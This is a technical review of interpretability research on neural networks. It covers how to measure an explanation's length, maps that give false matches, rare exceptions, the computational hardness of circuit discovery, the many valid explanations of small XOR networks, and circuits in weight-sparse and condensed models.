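Suppose a network has stored the 100 sums modulo 10, and a researcher claims that it adds. The rule takes 50 bits, as before. To make the stored entries behave like an adder, the map has to look up the right value for each one, so it must contain the table, which takes 332 bits. The total is about 382 bits, more than the table alone, so the adder is no longer the simpler explanation once the map is counted.

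The map can be the longest part of an explanation, even when it is linear. A rotation of 16 activations has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 independent angles, which take 960 bits at 8 bits each, far more than a short formula needs. A researcher can save bits by describing only the directions that the algorithm uses, but a comparison between two short algorithms may still depend mostly on their maps.

Counting the map from activations to variables as part of an explanation's length can also help identify better variables. In Othello-GPT, a linear map is enough for "mine" and "yours" but not for "black" and "white". Using "mine" and "yours" doesn't make the algorithm longer, so this description, which researchers eventually adopted, is shorter in total.

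There is no standard way to measure a map's length. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers it is supposed to find in a network. Sutter and colleagues list several attempted solutions, none of which settled the debate. Some researchers tested how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, some plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and others trained probes to give the shortest description.

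Testing on new inputs helps here too. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different names, even a complex map no longer matched the random network, but it still matched the trained one perfectly. The map for the random network had evidently depended on the names used in training, like a table that lacks entries for new cases.

The simplest precaution is to allow only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. If a language model did, linear maps would miss that variable. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to favour linear maps in the experiment with names but can't formally justify this preference.

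### Short maps that mislead

A short linear map can also give a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. When rotations did not reveal it, they added a linear map that mixes just two of the rotated coordinates. Swaps then changed the tens digit as the schoolbook method predicts.

Closer inspection showed how the map achieved this. One direction in the activations separates sums with a carry from sums without one. Pushing the activations along another direction raises or lowers the answer by 10. The map links the two, so copying a value from the first direction moves the activations along the second. The model doesn't seem to use this link, because removing both directions lowered its accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions.

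Models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use these directions. But the same method linked the carry to changes other than 10, which no way of adding requires. In another language model, the method even made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Counting bits wouldn't expose such a link, because mixing two coordinates adds only four 8-bit numbers, or 32 bits, to the map. Limiting how far a map can amplify its input, as Sun and Toneva do for their linear maps, would rule out some of these links. But Sutter and colleagues prove that even rotations, which amplify nothing, can create them under stricter conditions. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the network depends on the directions they found. It is a good sign if the same direction distinguishes the inputs and changes the output,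 as happened when the researchers tested ordinary subject-verb agreement.

### When the exceptions matter most

An explanation may accurately describe what a network usually does but still leave out the cases that people most need to know about. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this argument in an AI Frontiers essay. They also doubt that a terabyte-sized model can be explained briefly, because if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same.

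Hendrycks and Hiscott believe that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules were enough to detect pedestrians in images, people would have solved that problem long ago. Compressing the model into a short explanation leaves out these cases, where risks often arise. They also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for explanations can make people overlook exceptions.

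The comparison of sizes is the weakest part of the argument, because a network can have many details that don't affect a given behaviour, like the 22 bits that surprise accounting left out of Hilton's Boolean circuit. But Lillicrap and Kording's point about facts that have to be stored one by one supports the claim that no short rule can replace most of a large model.

There is also some evidence that simplification does the most harm in unusual cases. Friedman and colleagues cite a study by Hooker and colleagues in which pruning image classifiers mainly hurt performance on certain images, which people also tend to find harder. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention DeepMind's analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components for one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

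Missing a rare exception barely lowers an explanation's score on ordinary measures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, an explanation that leaves this out is still right 99.9999% of the time. Measuring description length doesn't help either, because a dangerous exception takes no more bits to list than a harmless one. For safety, researchers would have to decide which errors matter most before they simplify.

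Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They point out that such methods can already change how models behave. But a description of broad patterns is also a compression, so it can miss rare cases too.

### Rules with their exceptions

One could argue that a rule with a list of exceptions is still an explanation, and often shorter than a table of every input and output. If a network has only 100 possible inputs, a researcher can check them all and list every exception. Knowing the rule also makes it easier to look for exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, knew which heads count characters, so they could see what else those heads attended to and discovered that "@@" disrupts line breaking.

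Nobody can check every input to a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Random testing finds common exceptions, but a million random prompts still have a 37% chance of missing an exception that occurs once in a million prompts.

Researchers who look for a single circuit can miss even common exceptions. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of sums and questions about boxes. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the scores of the circuits they had found for each task alone. But those separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit therefore combined two mechanisms, although its high scores did not show this.

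One proposed method groups the examples by which connections matter for each, then finds a circuit for every group. The result resembles a list of rules, each with the examples it covers, and nobody has to label the examples beforehand. The groups are still hypotheses, though, and the method can find only mechanisms that the examples activate.

Some exceptions have no visible effect on familiar inputs. A few of the bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained classified new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. The rule determined the output on new strings only in one-layer networks trained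 without weight decay, which fits the idea that weight decay removes unneeded mechanisms.

A list of exceptions compiled from familiar strings would have missed this one. So for large models, the reply works only for exceptions that someone has found or knows how to look for. An explanation can still be useful if it comes with a statement of where it applies, which Li and colleagues compare to the tolerances given for a measuring instrument. For example, an account of how a model adds numbers below 100, with a list of its known errors, can be reliable within that range. But it can't rule out the unknown failures that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

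## Can the simplest explanation be found, and is there only one?

Even if an explanation is simpler than every alternative researchers have considered, there may be a still simpler one that nobody has thought of. No general method can rule this out, because Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is uncomputable. Running every program shorter than the explanation might reveal one that produces the same output, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that the explanation is as short as possible. Some of those programs never stop, and no procedure can always distinguish them from programs that are just slow.

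A network has a finite number of parts, so we could in principle test every combination of them, but this would take too long in practice. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years.

### Hard and easy questions about circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a cleverer method could avoid testing every combination. They looked at networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate part. A circuit is "sufficient" if it gives the same output on its own as the whole network.

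Suppose we want a sufficient circuit of at most 20 neurons for one particular input. We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it and comparing the outputs, but finding one is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving such problems that is always right and stays fast as they grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

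If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a circuit that gives the right output for a million of them may still fail on another. This version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why simplified networks, like those of Friedman and colleagues, can match the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones.

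Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow. Finding one that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. The proofs also cover methods that occasionally give a wrong answer or take too long.

| Question | For a given input | For all inputs |
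|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | hard | harder |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | hard | hard |
| Which small set of neurons changes the output when we remove it? | hard | hard |
| Can the network lose any few neurons from a chosen group without changing its output? | hard, but feasible for a small group | hard |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one neuron that we know it needs? | feasible | unknown |

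Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit of the kind in the last row "quasi-minimal". Such a circuit is easy to find. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, which we list in any order. The whole network gives the right output, and we assume that the output is wrong with all the neurons removed. If we remove them one by one, the output must change from right to wrong at some neuron. To find such a neuron, we start by removing the first 500. If the output is still right, there is one in the second half of the list, and if not, there is one in the first half. We keep halving the list in this way and reach a single neuron after about ten tests. The result is a working circuit and a neuron that it can't do without, but hundreds of its other neurons may be idle.

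Many automated methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the behaviour hardly changes. These methods are fast, so they are unlikely to solve the computationally hard problems in general. For example, a method that tests neurons one at a time will keep two neurons whose only effect is to cancel each other out. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits they find often contain unnecessary parts.

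### What the hardness results mean for trained networks

These worst-case results imply that every fast method fails on some networks, but a particular trained network may not be one of them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training may produce networks whose structure makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this. They cite studies in which the methods returned circuits that were unfaithful or too large.

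Those failures could also be due to poor methods. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections in the published greater-than circuit by dropping them one at a time, so improving it didn't require a difficult search. The proofs also require a circuit to reproduce the network's output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a small loss. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate circuits to future work.

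Finding the smallest circuit is also a different problem from finding the shortest explanation. If an automated search returns a circuit with 400 connections, the network may not need all of them, but the hardness results are not evidence that a simpler mechanism exists.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can test every circuit in a very small network, but they may find that many pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer for all inputs.

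They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR. The gates had to fit the activations at every step from input to output. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They required a perfect match rate when they swapped activations between inputs. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, with at least one for each.

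In another network trained on XOR, a first-layer neuron has more than one interpretation. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. To treat it as a logic gate, we have to choose a cutoff above which it counts as "on". With a cutoff of 0.321, the neuron means "neither input is 1". With a cutoff of −0.003, it means "the inputs are not both 1". One of the network's circuits has 24 interpretations, of which 12 use the first meaning and 12 use the second.

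The neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, and both meanings follow from this. A description that allows for degrees of activation needs only this fact, so some of the 24 interpretations conflict only because Méloux and colleagues described the network in terms of logic gates.

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700.

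### Do stricter tests leave only one?

Swapping activations is a stricter test than running a circuit alone. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR for the network in the example, and only four passed the swapping test. Preferring circuits with fewer parts did not narrow the choice to one either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. Measuring length in bits has the same weakness, since a difference of a few bits may depend on the language we chose.

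The count of 85 circuits is based only on faithfulness, so tests of minimality and completeness might rule out some of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out, but they did not test how many explanations would meet this standard.

XOR is also an unusually weak test, because it has only four possible inputs. A network that adds modulo 113 has to get thousands of sums right, so there are many more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But the problem does not seem confined to XOR, since they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

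Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not mind having several explanations. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. But someone who wants to know whether a network has one mechanism or several has a problem if both answers pass the same tests.

### Grouping equivalent explanations

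Sun and Toneva respond to these results by comparing groups of networks instead of individual circuits. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted separately might then count as one.

It is impossible to list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, and assume that these variants have the same interpretation as the original. They then compare hidden activations to see whether a variant is closer to its own original or to a different network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each result should be about equally likely. The score is

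congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often the variant is closer to its own original. With 100 rounds, s = 100 gives a score of 1, which means that the test can't tell the networks apart. If the variant is always closer to its original, s is 200 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task for which they knew the right answer. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution scored high when compared with each other. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against counting methods.

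The researchers also applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, using sentences about Mary and John that the models had to complete. Scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If a large model and a small one are equivalent, researchers may only have to interpret the small one.

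Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text scored 0.48 against GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. That is higher than the average for two sorting methods, although predicting text and identifying parts of speech hardly seem to share an algorithm. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and for the sentences about names, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found.

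Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on how much detail they include. A table of sums and an adder are equivalent if we describe only inputs and outputs, but if we describe every weight, a network is equivalent only to itself. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful definition of equivalence has to fix a level of detail, but their method doesn't show which level is right. The method can therefore reduce the number of competing explanations, but it can't settle whether, for example, the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one.

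### Training a network with few connections

Another response is to change the network instead of searching harder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

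They wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when the activity of everything outside it was replaced with its average over the training text. The sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

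As with larger feature dictionaries, a circuit with fewer connections doesn't automatically have a shorter description, because each connection takes more bits to name when there are more possible connections to choose from. But this effect is small. In a network with 1,000 times as many possible connections, naming one takes about 10 extra bits. Even if each connection took 30 bits to name instead of 20, a circuit with a sixteenth as many connections would take less than a tenth as many bits to describe.

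The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second, so the model can close the string with the same type of mark.

The circuit for closing lists of lists is more surprising, because it averages a bracket signal over all the tokens so far instead of counting opening brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two brackets in 80 tokens give only 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Someone who had accepted the simpler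 explanation that the model counts brackets would not have predicted this error.

These examples are among the easiest, since the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In more complex tasks, single neurons still served several functions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them says that having to train new models is a downside, which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

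Later studies disagree about how much the circuits explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood one at a time, unlike in ordinary models. But a researcher who replicated the main results argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits may not reflect the model's "true computations". If so, a circuit can look simpler than the network's actual computation, even when the network was trained to be simple.

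### Shrinking circuits in existing models

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from models that are already trained and reshapes them for one behaviour at a time. The goal is to keep as few connections between components as possible, provided that

accuracy on the task ≥ original accuracy − 0.05,

perplexity on other text ≤ 1.05 × original perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the second condition protects its general ability.

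In each round, the method ranks the connections by estimated importance and cuts the lowest-ranked 30%. It then trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, so that the remaining connections reproduce the original model's predictions, while leaving the original weights unchanged. If the model still meets both conditions, the method keeps the cut. Otherwise, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

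Senthil Kumar tested this on eight models with up to four billion parameters and on four behaviours, including completing sentences about two names and continuing repeated sequences. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one the best existing method found in the unchanged model. On average, it had about an eighth as many connections. The reduction was about 18-fold for names and repeated sequences, but only 2.7-fold for completing descriptions of Python functions. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without the adapter, the circuits were 7.4 times as large on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

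Some of the condensed circuits were small enough to test exhaustively. A circuit with 13 connections has only 8,192 subsets, so a computer can check them all even though the general problem is hard. Of 19 such circuits, 11 contained no smaller circuit that met the accuracy requirement. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 connections where three were enough. These tests considered only the connections inside each circuit, so a smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the model.

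The number of connections leaves out some of the complexity, because an entire MLP layer counts as one component and the adapter doesn't count at all. If the adapter performs part of the computation, a fair comparison of length would have to include it, just as it has to include the map in causal abstraction. The adapted models also became slightly worse at predicting text from a collection that the method had not used, with a median increase in perplexity of 9%.

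### What a retrained network shows about the original

Suppose a network that adds modulo 10 contains both a lookup table and an adder. Retraining it to use fewer connections might remove either one and leave the other. A correct explanation of the retrained network would then describe only one of the original network's two mechanisms.

Something like this seems to have happened with the names task. In GPT-2 small, a search of the unchanged model found 25 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with 36 others. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26. It kept all three name movers but lost three of the eight backup heads. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it. Someone who studied only this circuit would learn less about how the original model compensates for damage.

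Retraining may also make a network follow a simple algorithm more closely than it did before. To test this, Senthil Kumar changed the information that tells the model which name occurs twice. According to Wang and colleagues' explanation of the original model, this should change the answer. It did in 93% of cases in the retrained, condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% of cases in the original model.

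A small circuit in a retrained network shows that the task doesn't require a complicated one, but not why the original circuit is larger. The original network may spread the computation over more connections, as the search without the adapter suggests. Or it may contain a small circuit that the search missed, since no fast search is certain to find the smallest. Even if the original network does use more connections, they may all belong to one mechanism, like the 90 reader heads that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B.

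Researchers can check how much carries over by comparing the two models directly. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could test this, they were also better than equally small circuits from the original models at predicting where those models would make mistakes. This agreement is encouraging, but a different mechanism could produce the same outputs.

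Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, adding "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary. The results suggest that both models represent the same information, but not that they compute it in the same steps.

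A known risk is that a replacement model will take different steps from the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines this in a small logical network whose computation is known. Transcoders could match the network's behaviour while replacing a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, which hides how the network gets its answer.

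The bracket circuit provides better evidence about ordinary models, because it predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long nested lists, as we would expect if they average over tokens too. They could fail for some other reason, though, so researchers would still have to find the averaging step in these models and test the effect of changing it.
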